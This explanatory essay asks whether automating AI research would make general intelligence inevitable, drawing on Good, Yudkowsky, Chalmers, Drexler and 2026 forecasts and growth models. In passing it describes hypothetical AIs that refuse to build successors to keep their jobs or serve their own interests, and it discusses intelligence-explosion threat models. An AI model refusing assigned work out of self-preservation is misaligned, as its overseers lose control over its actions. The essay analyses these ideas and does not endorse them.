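# Would Automated AI Research Make General Intelligence Inevitable?

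## What automated AI research and general intelligence mean

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to build better AI systems. In its modest form, a programmer at an AI company hands a coding task to a model and checks the result. In its complete form, AI systems choose what to study, write the software, run the experiments and train the next model, with no human work. Some people argue that once a system can do all of this, general intelligence must follow, regardless of the approach the research starts from or how much energy and computing power it uses. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote about machines that would design better machines as early as 1965.

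People who discuss the argument often misunderstand each other because its main terms are loosely defined. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses "AI R&D" for all scientific and engineering work that improves the capabilities of AI systems, including data collection and chip design. It counts any use of AI that speeds up this work as automation. By that standard, automation is well under way. The inevitability argument, however, concerns full automation, in which the research needs no people.

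### Where AI progress comes from

AI models improve when developers add computing power, find better algorithms, or gather more and better data. Computing power, or compute, is the amount of calculation that chips perform. The term usually refers to training compute, which is used to make a model. During training, chips process enormous amounts of text, code and other examples, and adjust the model's internal numbers (its weights) to improve its predictions. Companies also use compute to test research ideas (experiment compute) and to run finished models (inference compute). An AI system that does research needs inference compute to think and experiment compute to test its ideas.

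Algorithms are the methods developers use to turn compute and data into a model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so a method that needs half as much compute doubles efficiency. The paper gives the example of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Between 2019 and 2026, better methods cut the training compute needed to match GPT-2 at predicting text by a factor of 700, which means that efficiency doubled about every nine months.

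Compute and algorithms multiply:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

Suppose a company buys three times as many chips and runs them for as long as before, while its researchers triple algorithmic efficiency. Its effective compute rises ninefold, so the new model should be about as capable as one trained with the old methods on nine times the compute. The equivalence is only approximate because some methods help large models more than small ones, and an improvement in predicting text may not bring an equal improvement in useful work. A single efficiency number doesn't reflect either problem, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge.

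Data fits less neatly into this product, and Cunningham and colleagues treat it as a separate input to capabilities. A model cannot learn a skill from examples that nobody has collected or generated, and for some skills the examples have to come from outside the computer. An AI researcher can improve algorithms most directly, because that work consists of thinking, programming and running tests, while adding more chips requires factories and money.

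### One cycle of AI research

Suppose a team suspects that a different rule for adjusting a model's weights would let the model train with less compute. The team first has to decide whether the idea is worth trying, since the same chips could be used to test other ideas. An automated system would have to take into account what people had already tried, come up with new hypotheses, estimate which were likely to work, and divide the compute among them. This takes research taste, the skill of choosing which questions and experiments are worth the effort and judging what the results mean.

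Next, an automated system would have to write the code, adding the new rule to a large existing program without breaking the rest, and find its own bugs. It might also have to make materials for the experiment, such as datasets or simulated environments in which a model practises a task. An employee of a leading AI company told the Georgetown workshop that he was using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand such environments, far more than he could have made alone.

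The first experiments use small models because training a large one is too expensive a way to find out whether an untested rule works. The team trains several models with the new rule and several with the old one. An automated system would have to launch these runs, notice when one crashes or goes wrong, and get it running again.

The new rule may have scored higher because of luck, a bug, or because the team tuned it more carefully than the old one. It may also help small models but not large ones. To interpret the results, an automated system would have to tell these cases apart, order more experiments where the answer was unclear, and eventually recommend the rule or drop it.

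If the rule passes its tests, the team adds it to a large training run along with other changes that have passed theirs. Large runs usually begin with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict huge amounts of text, and then move to post-training, in which developers use examples, feedback and practice tasks to shape that raw ability into useful behaviour. An automated system would have to choose which changes to combine, and it would have to keep a large cluster of chips working for the whole run. A bad decision at this stage wastes far more computing time than one in a small experiment.

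Finally, the team evaluates the new model. Developers already use large language models (LLMs) to grade other models' answers on a massive scale, a practice known as "LLM-as-a-judge". Full automation would also require a system to design tests hard enough for the new model, notice when a good score hides a weakness, and turn what it learns into the next research question. If the new model is a better researcher than the old one, it can take over the work for the next cycle.

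Toner and colleagues divide the tasks of AI research into four levels. From lowest to highest, these are software and hardware engineering, conducting experiments, ideation (proposing experiments and drawing lessons from them), and strategy and leadership. Full automation requires all four. In January 2026 Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmarks, or standard tests, for the top two levels, so the available scores covered only the lower two. They also exclude raising money, hiring and buying hardware from the core of AI research, though no company could do the research without these activities.

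*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, divides the work more finely, into six categories and more than sixty tasks. It rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. At 4, AI completes most of the task from a general request, but a person still supervises, corrects and approves. The ratings are subjective. The list also describes how people do research today, and AI systems may not need to do everything on it. For example, they might never write a summary memo for colleagues if they have other ways of sharing what they know.

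Some systems already carry out much of the cycle on a small scale. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) presents The AI Scientist, a system that thinks of research ideas, writes code, runs experiments, analyses the data, writes a paper and reviews it. One of its manuscripts passed the first round of peer review at a workshop of a major machine learning conference. This was a low bar, since the workshop accepted 70 percent of submissions, and writing a paper is much less than building a stronger successor.

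*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test, in which leading models tried to discover a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. In the human-written technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The leading models' best attempts achieved 15 percent of its performance gain, after using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments. These early results cover only one technique, but they concern the ability to come up with ideas, which older benchmarks didn't test.

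"Full automation" can also mean different things. Cunningham's *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) collects terms that writers have used since 1965, several of which differ mainly in how well the automated research has to work. The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra uses "adequacy" for the point when machines can just barely keep a sector going without people. "Parity" is the point when removing the AI systems would slow the sector more than removing all the humans, and "supremacy" is the point when removing the humans would raise productivity. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden set a much more demanding standard for automated AI research. Their standard requires AI that can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, which amounts to 900 times the human research effort. A laboratory at adequacy would also need no human work, but it might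 make slower progress than a laboratory with people in it.

### What counts as general intelligence

General intelligence is the ability to do, or learn to do, nearly all the cognitive work that people can do. This definition concerns work, so it leaves open whether a machine is conscious or thinks the way people do. Many writers call a machine with this ability "artificial general intelligence", or AGI.

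Other definitions are weaker or stronger, and today's strongest models meet some of the weaker ones. These models can converse, write, program and answer specialist questions in more subjects than any one person knows. If general intelligence means broad competence at written tasks, one can reasonably say it has arrived. The words "or learn to do" make the definition more demanding. A new accountant learns a firm's habits from a few examples and still remembers them the next month. Toner and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that AI systems had no comparable way to accumulate skills over time, and could use only what they had been trained on or given for the task at hand. They also stressed sample efficiency, or how little data a system needs to learn a new task.

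Many forecasters avoid the term "general intelligence" and instead define a threshold by a particular kind of work an AI could do. The narrowest such threshold beyond coding in Cunningham's survey is the "superhuman AI researcher" of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues. Such a system matches the top human researcher in the field, works more quickly, and costs so little that a company can run many copies at once. Holden Karnofsky's "PASTA" (2021) covers all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. *AI 2027* reserves "artificial superintelligence" for a system much better than the best human at every cognitive task, which is more than general intelligence requires.

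A superhuman AI researcher might not be able to run a law firm. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate narrow capabilities, which help improve AI algorithms, from broad capabilities, which matter for the rest of the world's work. The inevitability argument depends on narrow capabilities leading to broad ones.

### Four ideas behind "recursive self-improvement"

Much of the writing on automated AI research uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" (RSI), but people mean very different things by it. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four ideas the phrase is often used for.

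| Idea | Definition |
|---|---|
| Feedback loop | What a system produces today becomes an input to the system tomorrow |
| R&D automatability | AI can, on its own, make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers, at the same cost |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | AI progress speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute |
| Intelligence explosion | AI capabilities reach infinity in finite time |

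Arguably, most technologies feed back into their own development in some way, as when engineers use computers to design better computers. Such a feedback loop can exist for decades and contribute very little to the technology's progress.

Automatability concerns what AI could do, so a job could be automatable even while regulation or slow adoption kept people in it. The definition also includes a condition on cost, which a system that matched human researchers at a thousand times the price would fail. That system would still count as an automated researcher in the inevitability argument, which sets cost aside.

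Acceleration in AI progress is self-sustaining if it would continue with staff and chips held constant. If AI improves faster each year while companies keep adding both, the additions may explain the whole speed-up. Suppose staff and chips stay constant and some measure of AI capability doubles every 12 months. Growth is then fast and exponential, but it is not accelerating in the relevant sense, because each doubling takes as long as the last. If instead the first doubling takes 12 months, the second 6, the third 4, the fourth 3, and the *n*th 12/*n*, the acceleration is self-sustaining. Capability still remains finite on every date, because the sum 12 + 6 + 4 + 3 + … grows without limit, so an infinite number of doublings would take forever.

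An intelligence explosion in the strict sense requires the doubling times to shrink faster. If each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before, the total is

12 + 9 + 6.75 + … = 12 / (1 − 0.75) = 48 months

and an infinite number of doublings fits into four years. No real quantity can do this, so the strict definition describes a property of an equation, and any real process that followed the equation for a while would have to leave it at some point. David Roodman, who fitted an equation of this type to the history of world output, remarked that an actual explosion "wouldn't reach infinity, but it could be big". Most people who speak of an intelligence explosion mean something looser, a very fast, runaway growth in AI capabilities. An acceleration can also be temporary, since the forces that drive it may weaken as AI advances.

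Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, who co-wrote the paper, work at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. In a note for METR, they list who uses RSI in which sense. Andrej Karpathy, Dwarkesh Patel and Elon Musk have applied it to any feedback from a model's capabilities to the improvement of models. Nathan Lambert reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, which covers both self-sustaining acceleration and a strict explosion. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic mean a system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy. The *Technical primer* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), dated November 2026, likewise describes a process that needs no human intervention. In June 2026 Clark used two senses, distinguishing a "maximalist" version, in which an AI system designs its successor, from a "prosaic"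 one, in which the productivity of AI laboratories rises at a compounding rate.

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in recursive self-improvement (RSI) refers to. A model that helps train its successor produces a different model and does not itself change. A forum post, *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?*, calls this the "easy" kind of RSI. In the "hard" kind, an AI rebuilds its own design and keeps the same memories and goals. The inevitability argument needs only the easy kind. Whitfill, Cunningham and their co-authors gave up RSI as a technical term and instead ask how strong the feedback is and whether it is enough for self-sustaining acceleration.

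### Automation in late 2026

AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that its model Claude had written 80 percent of the code merged into the company's software. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the share had been below 5 percent before the preview release of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. AI agents also repair research infrastructure and run experiments, and in some projects they propose and test their own ideas. People still set research priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue, as AISI reported on November 30.

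## The argument for inevitability and its premises

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

Most versions of the argument start from a single paragraph in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and its successors could do the same. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that human intelligence would fall far behind.

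The word "unquestionably" applies only once the machine exists. Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build one within the twentieth century. He expected the price to be exceedingly high and doubted that anyone would pay it. He cited an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100 billion to the world, and he valued the machine at perhaps a million times as much, but he thought funders were unlikely to offer more than a thousandth of Keynes's value. He also recalled a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. Good answered that the machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment.

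The inevitability argument starts from a system that may be skilled only at AI research, whereas Good's machine outdoes people at everything and so has passed general intelligence before the intelligence explosion begins.

### Yudkowsky's seed AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, put the start of the process earlier, with a "seed AI" designed to understand and modify itself. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), he called it "possible" that AIs would improve enormously past the human level, and very quickly. His reasons included recursive self-enhancement, extra hardware, and the speed of transistors compared with neurons.

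Yudkowsky did not think self-improvement could replace an understanding of intelligence. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), quoted in Nathan Lambert's *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), he wrote that seed AI "is not a workaround that avoids the challenge of general intelligence". In his account, a seed AI would gain from working on itself only once it had some intelligence. True recursive self-improvement would come after general intelligence, whereas in the inevitability argument it comes before.

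In his post *Recursive Self-Improvement* (2008), Yudkowsky argued that a process that is good at improving other processes, once turned on itself, should either flatline or "FOOM", his word for a sudden runaway rise. He thought steady progress at a human pace was extremely unlikely. The post is famous for the runaway rise, though it allows for either outcome.

Yudkowsky came closest to claiming inevitability, whatever resources it required, six days later in his 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. While criticising people who hoped to build AI without understanding how intelligence works, he granted that two of their methods, copying a human brain from detailed scans and evolving an AI by brute force, would eventually succeed given enough time and resources. The second might take a computer the size of the Moon. Hanson replied that anyone can produce runaway growth in theory by picking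 two things that speed each other up and ignoring everything else, including diminishing returns. He said a real explosion would need a feedback loop much stronger than the forces that dampen it.

### Chalmers and "absent defeaters"

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) turned these ideas into an argument with explicit premises. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argues that there will be AI within centuries, that AI will lead to AI+ within decades, and that AI+ will lead to AI++ within decades after that. He put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over half, and said he would be surprised to see it within thirty years.

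Every premise includes the proviso "absent defeaters". Chalmers defines a defeater as anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their abilities to create other intelligent systems. Some defeaters are circumstances, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy or money. Others concern motivation. People might decide against building AI+, or governments might ban the work and enforce the ban. An AI+ might also decline to build a successor, either because its designers made it that way or because it saw that a successor would not be in its interests. Chalmers considers motivational defeaters the most likely.

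The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, in a critical account carried by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), took the proviso to mean "absent anything that may get in the way". On that reading the argument is nearly empty, since its conclusion is only that superintelligence will come unless something stops it. Chalmers had ruled this reading out. If nobody could design a machine smarter than a human, however willing and well funded they were, his argument would be wrong, and he could not appeal to a defeater to save it. He conceded that resource limits make it harder to distinguish lacking an ability from being prevented from using it, since a researcher without enough computers might be in either position.

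In a reply to 26 commentaries, Chalmers (2012) kept the proviso and still expected superintelligent systems within centuries "unless certain specific defeating conditions obtain". His conclusion could therefore be true even if nobody ever builds one. He also sets aside shortages of energy and money, so his conclusion doesn't support the claim that general intelligence would arrive whatever it cost.

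The step from AI+ to AI++ depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis: a gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. He also gives a version without the word "intelligence". Let G be some measurable ability, such as programming. Suppose people can build a system whose G is greater than their own by a factor δ, and suppose that each later gain in G brings at least a proportionate gain in the G a system can give its successor. After *n* generations,

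G ≥ δⁿ × (the human level of G)

If each system is 10 percent better than its maker (δ = 1.1), G is more than a hundred times the human level after 49 generations.

This result covers only an ability that can be used to increase itself, such as programming. Chalmers calls it an open question how far other abilities, such as doing science or making peace, would rise along with it. He lists this gap between narrow and broad capabilities among the obstacles to his own argument. He also remarks that a system well below people in overall intelligence could start the process, provided it could design a better system. The inevitability argument begins from a system like this, but Chalmers thinks it far from obvious that one would exist.

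### The argument in four premises

Suppose that someone has built an automated AI researcher. The inevitability argument then runs as follows:

1. Some line of research leads to general intelligence.
2. A sufficiently capable automated researcher can find that line and follow it, even from a bad starting point.
3. Its progress does not run out first for lack of ideas, compute, data or judgment.
4. Someone keeps paying for the work and permitting it.

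Therefore, general intelligence arrives.

The conclusion follows if one reads the premises generously. An automated researcher that can find the way to general intelligence may never look for it. Its owner might keep it busy making existing chatbots cheaper, or it might refuse the work, like the machine in Good's story. So the people paying have to want general intelligence, or at least research that leads there, the system has to cooperate, and the work has to continue for long enough.

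Even then, the conclusion is only as certain as the premises together. If someone gives the first premise a 90 percent chance, and each later one a 90 percent chance assuming the earlier ones hold, the argument supports the conclusion with a probability of about 66 percent. That would make general intelligence likely, but not inevitable.

If no line of research leads to general intelligence, an automated researcher could improve its algorithms forever and never get there. Chalmers gives two reasons to think such a line exists. The brain appears to be a machine made of parts that obey physical laws, so people should eventually be able to simulate one closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. And evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it faster.

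Critics such as the physicist Roger Penrose argue that no ordinary computer program could do what the brain does. Chalmers replies that his argument doesn't require an ordinary computer, since people could build machines that exploit whatever physical processes the brain uses. The reply works less well for an automated researcher that can only write software, because it would need someone else to build such a machine. Still, human brains show that general intelligence is physically possible, so the premise that a path to it exists is the easiest of the four to defend.

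An automated researcher that cannot find the path to general intelligence might spend centuries perfecting an approach that cannot work. It could reach a point where every small change makes the system worse, even though a very different design would be better. Chalmers thinks such traps are unlikely to prevent success because there are so many possible designs, and because a designer can switch to a very different one instead of making only small changes. If "sufficiently capable" in the premise means "capable enough to find the way to general intelligence", the premise is true by definition, and critics can call the argument circular.

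A researcher on the right path could also stall. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, describes how this might happen. The rapid improvement in AI so far might be the steep part of an S-shaped curve that later flattens. Adding compute and data might not produce the judgment that separates a great researcher from a competent one, in which case further progress would need a new idea, perhaps a replacement for the Transformer, the design behind all current leading models. Or the world might not make enough chips and electricity. Favaro and Clark consider a stall unlikely because no ability they can measure has yet shown signs of levelling off.

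Without continued money and permission, general intelligence may be possible and even within reach, and still never arrive.

### Eventually, soon, or whatever anyone does

People who call general intelligence inevitable may mean that it will arrive eventually, that it will arrive soon, or that nobody can prevent it. The four premises support only eventual arrival. All four could be true even if the research stalled for fifty years and then resumed.

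To show that general intelligence will arrive soon, one would also have to show how fast the automated researcher works and how much research remains. This claim is easier to defend than inevitability in one respect, because the money and permission need to last only a few years.

General intelligence is impossible to prevent only if the people who fund and permit the work could not stop it even if they tried. The four premises include only the weaker claim that they don't stop it. Similarly, a dropped glass is certain to break if nobody catches it, even when someone could.

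Chalmers considers one way to close this gap. If the first AI+ greatly values creating even more intelligent systems, a believer in the singularity might say that an explosion "will then be inevitable", and Chalmers thinks this may well be right. But if other AI+ systems came first, they might be able to control it and block the path. He also reports that cadets and staff at the US military academy at West Point agreed in a discussion that the American government would not try to prevent AI+, since a ban would make it more likely that a foreign power developed it first. This is evidence about what governments would choose, but it doesn't show that a ban would fail.

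### Why a finite threshold is easier to reach

Most of the published debate concerns how fast AI would improve and how far. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected in the 2008 debate that an AI revolution would unfold gradually, over decades or centuries, like the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions. But he also thought historical trends gave reason to watch for a shift in the next century to a world economy growing hundreds of times faster. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2022) disputes the claim that self-improving systems will "quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human", and argues that it rests on implausible assumptions about growth. Someone could accept Thorstad's argument and still expect general intelligence to arrive eventually.

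General intelligence is a finite threshold, so reaching it doesn't require an explosion. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by the philosopher Toby Ord, gives a formula that makes this precise. Let A be a system's capability, and let f(A) be the rate at which capability grows once it has reached A. The time needed to climb from a starting level A₀ to a target A′ is

t(A′) = ∫ dA / f(A), taken from A₀ to A′

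The formula adds up the time each small gain takes. The total is finite if f is continuous and stays above zero at every level from the start to the target. In a simple example, capability starts at 1, time is measured in years, and f(A) = Aᵖ. Capability initially grows at a rate of 1 unit per year, and p determines whether growth then speeds up or slows down.

| p | Kind of growth | Time to reach ten times the starting level |
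|---|---|---|
| 2 | Explosive: infinite after one year | 0.9 years |
| 1 | Exponential | 2.3 years |
| 0 | Linear | 9 years |
| −1 | Slower and slower | 49.5 years |

The slowest of the four takes 55 times as long as the fastest, which matters a great deal for safety and jobs, but all four eventually reach the target.

Progress can nevertheless continue forever without reaching the target. Chalmers imagines diminishing returns in which one generation improves by 10 percent, the next by 5 percent, the next by 2.5 percent, and so on. Every generation is better than the last, but the system never gets more than about 21 percent above where it started. It would reach general intelligence in the second generation if that lay 15 percent above the starting point, but would never reach it if it lay 30 percent above. In Ord's terms, f falls to zero before the target.

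### Who asserts what in 2026

In one of the most prominent recent forecasts, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) put the chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60 percent or more. Writing in issue 455 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, he defined this as a system that "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor", so his forecast was about what AI will be able to do. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported it that week as the chance that a model would fully train its successor, which is a stronger claim.

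Clark wrote in May that AI could not yet invent radical new ideas, but he doubted it would need to. He thinks the field advances mostly when people scale up a working system, see what breaks and fix it, and that AI is already good at much of this work. On this argument, an uncreative system could still keep improving itself, though more slowly. But the 60 percent estimate is for the arrival of an automated researcher, and general intelligence would be a further step.

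In an essay published on 4 June (Fortune, 2026), Favaro and Clark wrote that "recursive self-improvement is not inevitable", and that it could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. They used the term to mean full automation, so they were denying that an automated researcher is bound to arrive. This leaves open whether general intelligence would have to follow if one did. They sound more confident about that, and expect such a system's skills to carry over to the rest of science.

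Salvaggio reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel went further in November 2026, predicting that AI systems would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of months. Patel expected this to lead to AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. This adds a date to the inevitability argument, although Patel offered it as a prediction, not a proof. Salvaggio objects that recent gains owe much to training on tasks with answers a computer can check, such as coding and mathematics. He doubts that these gains show progress in the other abilities that self-improvement would need.

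Lambert, who builds and writes about language models, had warned against this kind of confidence in March. He wrote that recent changes in AI "almost make it seem like a foregone conclusion" that models can keep accelerating progress on their own. He expects friction in research to weaken the feedback loop, making progress closer to linear than exponential. But linear progress would still reach any given level of capability if it continued long enough, so his forecast is a much stronger objection to an intelligence explosion than to the eventual arrival of general intelligence.

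## Whether a complete AI researcher is already generally intelligent

The second premise of the inevitability argument depends on what "sufficiently capable" means. Suppose it means able to do everything a community of AI researchers does. Such a community learns new subjects when it needs them, argues about what to try next, and works out how to tell whether a model gives good legal or medical advice. A system that could do all this without people could probably learn most other cognitive work too, so it would already be generally intelligent. The circularity objection is that the premise is then true only because "sufficiently capable" already includes general intelligence.

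"Sufficiently capable" could instead mean very good at AI research and perhaps at nothing else. Such a system could find better algorithms and train better models, but it couldn't draft a contract or run a hospital ward. Under this definition the argument is no longer circular, but it needs another premise, that getting better at AI research eventually brings the ability to do nearly everything else.

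A defender could accept the circular reading and still use it for forecasting. If a complete AI researcher must be generally intelligent, general intelligence arrives no later than the complete researcher does, and a forecast of one is also a forecast of the other. But many people expect AI research to be automated early. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, think AI may take over AI research before most other work. Their reasons are that the research is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success, and that AI companies have a strong incentive to automate it and unmatched data on how they do it. They also say that AI could become superhuman in fields such as mathematics long before it does so generally. If AI research is automated before AI is generally intelligent, the argument depends largely on the further premise.

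### PASTA and AI services

Karnofsky's *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* introduced PASTA, a "process for automating scientific and technological advancement", partly to avoid debates about artificial general intelligence. He thought something narrower could transform the world. PASTA can be a single system or a collection. Karnofsky imagines some AIs that write papers or criticise designs, others that judge whether a paper is original or contains errors, and "manager" AIs that divide up the work. At some point the collection can do everything in science and technology that used to require a human, even if no single AI in it can.

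PASTA covers far more than AI research, but it leaves out a lot of ordinary work, such as running a law firm. Whether it is generally intelligent depends on how people build it. Karnofsky expects AIs to pick up generic human abilities during training, including the ability to learn from a textbook. An AI that could learn chemistry this way could presumably learn accounting too. If PASTA were instead a collection of specialized AIs with fixed skills, it couldn't learn accounting itself, but it might still invent an accounting program, since inventing software is part of advancing technology.

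In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) goes further in separating research automation from any single intelligent machine. He describes advanced AI as a set of services, such as translation or aircraft design, which can include developing new services. In his account, AI research consists of loosely connected tasks, none of which requires universal competence. A system that searches for better model designs doesn't need to know how to lay out a chip. Developers can automate these tasks one at a time, and the technology as a whole improves without any program rewriting itself.

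Drexler also separates learning from competence. People call children intelligent because they learn quickly, and experts intelligent because of what they can already do. An expert who lost the ability to form long-term memories could still solve hard problems. AI developers routinely separate the two. For example, a training process produces a translation system, which after release translates without learning anything more. So a research operation might be able to learn almost any job even though each of its products does only one.

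Drexler considers this enough for general intelligence, which he equates with an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities. He restates the view in a later essay, *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, writing that "nothing hinges on the generality of any tool". His account shows how AI research could become fully automatic without a single all-purpose agent, but it is still open to the circularity objection, because if the automated operation can develop any new service, it is already generally intelligent by his definition.

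The technology has also become less specialised than a reader of the 2019 report might have expected. Developers now usually train one large model on a wide range of material and then adapt it to particular jobs. The later essay gives these models a central role in interpreting requests, judging results and using other tools. An AI researcher built on one of them would start with some knowledge of law and medicine, so imagining a researcher that knows only AI is more useful for testing the argument than for predicting what will be built.

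### Salvaggio's question about the "self"

If the improvement happens across a collection of systems, it is hard to say what the "self" in self-improvement is. Salvaggio argues that where we draw the boundary of the system helps to show what it can do. If we count only one model, we leave out the people who choose its tasks and the programs that check its answers. Counting the whole company includes them, but then the "self" that improves is partly human.

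Salvaggio objects that a closed system may not contain enough variety to keep improving. AI agents are usually copies of the same trained model, so a thousand agents don't bring a thousand different backgrounds to a problem. He compares the result to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker, with the same sound repeating until it turns into noise. He doesn't rule out a solution, but says it would look very different from a swarm of agents working on tasks that a program can grade.

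Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the training behind the recent gains in coding and mathematics, depends on that kind of grading. A model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind of text that led to correct answers. A program can't check in the same way whether a research question was worth asking.

Salvaggio supports his case with *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), in which agents tackled research questions from unpublished papers and the papers' human authors graded the results. Salvaggio reports that the agents could do the engineering but otherwise "failed spectacularly". The study is more cautious, calling its evidence preliminary and allowing that automating AI research may not require the open-ended skills it tested. If so, Salvaggio's objection would be weaker evidence that an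 automated researcher is far off, but the gap between AI research and general intelligence would be wider, because such a researcher could be built without those skills.

### A model with two kinds of capability

Cunningham and colleagues describe this gap with a small mathematical model. It contains algorithmic efficiency, A, narrow capabilities, C₁, and broad capabilities, C₂.

The feedback loop runs only through C₁. A rise in A makes models better at AI research, so C₁ rises. Better AI researchers find improvements faster, which raises A again. The rise in A may also increase C₂, but in the model C₂ doesn't affect A. For example, an AI that becomes a better lawyer doesn't find better algorithms as a result.

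The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 percent. Three elasticities determine whether the loop speeds up:

- *a* is the direct effect of A on the rate of discovery, since past discoveries can make the next ones easier or harder
- *b* is the effect of C₁ on the rate of discovery
- *c* is the effect of A on C₁

The rate of discovery is the amount by which A rises in, say, a month. Algorithmic efficiency has self-sustaining acceleration if

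a + b × c > 1

In other words, a 1 percent rise in efficiency has to increase the rate of discovery by more than 1 percent. C₂ doesn't appear in the condition, so the loop could run faster and faster while AI barely improved at anything else.

For broad capabilities, one also needs to know how much of the progress in algorithms reaches them. Call this the pass-through: the percentage gain in C₂ from a 1 percent gain in A. The growth rate of C₂ is the growth rate of A multiplied by the pass-through. The pass-through can itself change as algorithms improve, and the "superelasticity", *s*, measures this. It is the percentage change in the pass-through when A rises by 1 percent. Broad capabilities accelerate if

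a + b × c + s > 1

If *s* is zero, the pass-through stays the same and broad capabilities accelerate whenever algorithms do. If *s* is negative, the pass-through shrinks, and broad capabilities accelerate only if the research loop speeds up enough to make up for it.

If *a* is 0.3, *b* is 0.5 and *c* is 2, the first condition holds, because 0.3 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.3. Each time A doubles, its growth rate rises by about 23 percent. If *s* is −0.5, each doubling of A also cuts the pass-through by about 29 percent. The second sum is then only 0.8, so the growth of broad capabilities slows by about 13 percent with each doubling, even as the AI's progress at AI research accelerates.

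For the inevitability argument, though, the size of the total gain matters more than acceleration. With a constant pass-through, C₂ can reach any finite level, provided A keeps rising without limit. With a superelasticity that stays at −0.5, it can't. If a 1 percent gain in A brings a 1 percent gain in C₂ at the start, the later gains shrink so quickly that C₂ never exceeds

e^(1 / 0.5) = e² ≈ 7.4 times its starting level

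however good the algorithms become. If general intelligence required ten times the starting level, this AI would never get there. The numbers are only illustrative, since capability has no natural unit, but they show how an endless improvement in algorithms could stop short of general intelligence.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the pass-through might shrink. Computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimisation tasks, so ordinary scaling might be enough for them to surpass people at improving algorithms, but other work might depend on data that AI companies don't have.

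Nobody has measured the superelasticity of broad capabilities. Cunningham and colleagues guess that the superelasticity of overall capability is close to zero, because capability has risen steadily as companies multiplied training compute. But their measure combines benchmark scores, so it may miss work that benchmarks don't cover. They also call the clean division between narrow and broad a strong simplification. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. A narrow acceleration would plausibly extend to much of mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check.

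### Two imagined systems

Suppose a system called the Optimiser could improve anything that a machine can score, and nothing else. It would not be generally intelligent, even if it beat every human at the tasks it could do. It could find a faster chip layout using a program that measures speed, or reduce the compute a training method uses if it could measure that compute. But it couldn't advise a client on whether to settle a lawsuit, because no program can score the advice.

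The Optimiser could still lead to general intelligence if someone gave it a score that only a generally intelligent system could achieve, even by cheating. The Optimiser couldn't devise that score itself unless a machine could already judge which scores were good. People would have to do this part of the research, so the Optimiser isn't a complete AI researcher. If they kept giving it the wrong scores, it could improve algorithms for centuries without producing general intelligence.

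The Workshop is a hypothetical system that can build a trained specialist for any task on request. When someone asks for a tax adviser, the Workshop gathers examples, then trains, tests and delivers a model. The Workshop can't give tax advice itself. But if its specialists count as part of it, it can learn to do nearly all cognitive work, so it is generally intelligent. Drexler's definition gives the same answer.

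If ordinary jobs don't come divided into tasks, the Workshop could build a specialist in coordinating other specialists, much as Drexler expects some services to coordinate others. An office manager who reads a complaint, for example, may have to notice that it raises a legal problem and decide whom to call. A more serious objection is that specialists may take too much time and data to train. If each one takes a year and a million examples, the Workshop will fail at jobs that change every month or have only a few examples to learn from. It could then build only some specialists, and "any task" would be an exaggeration.

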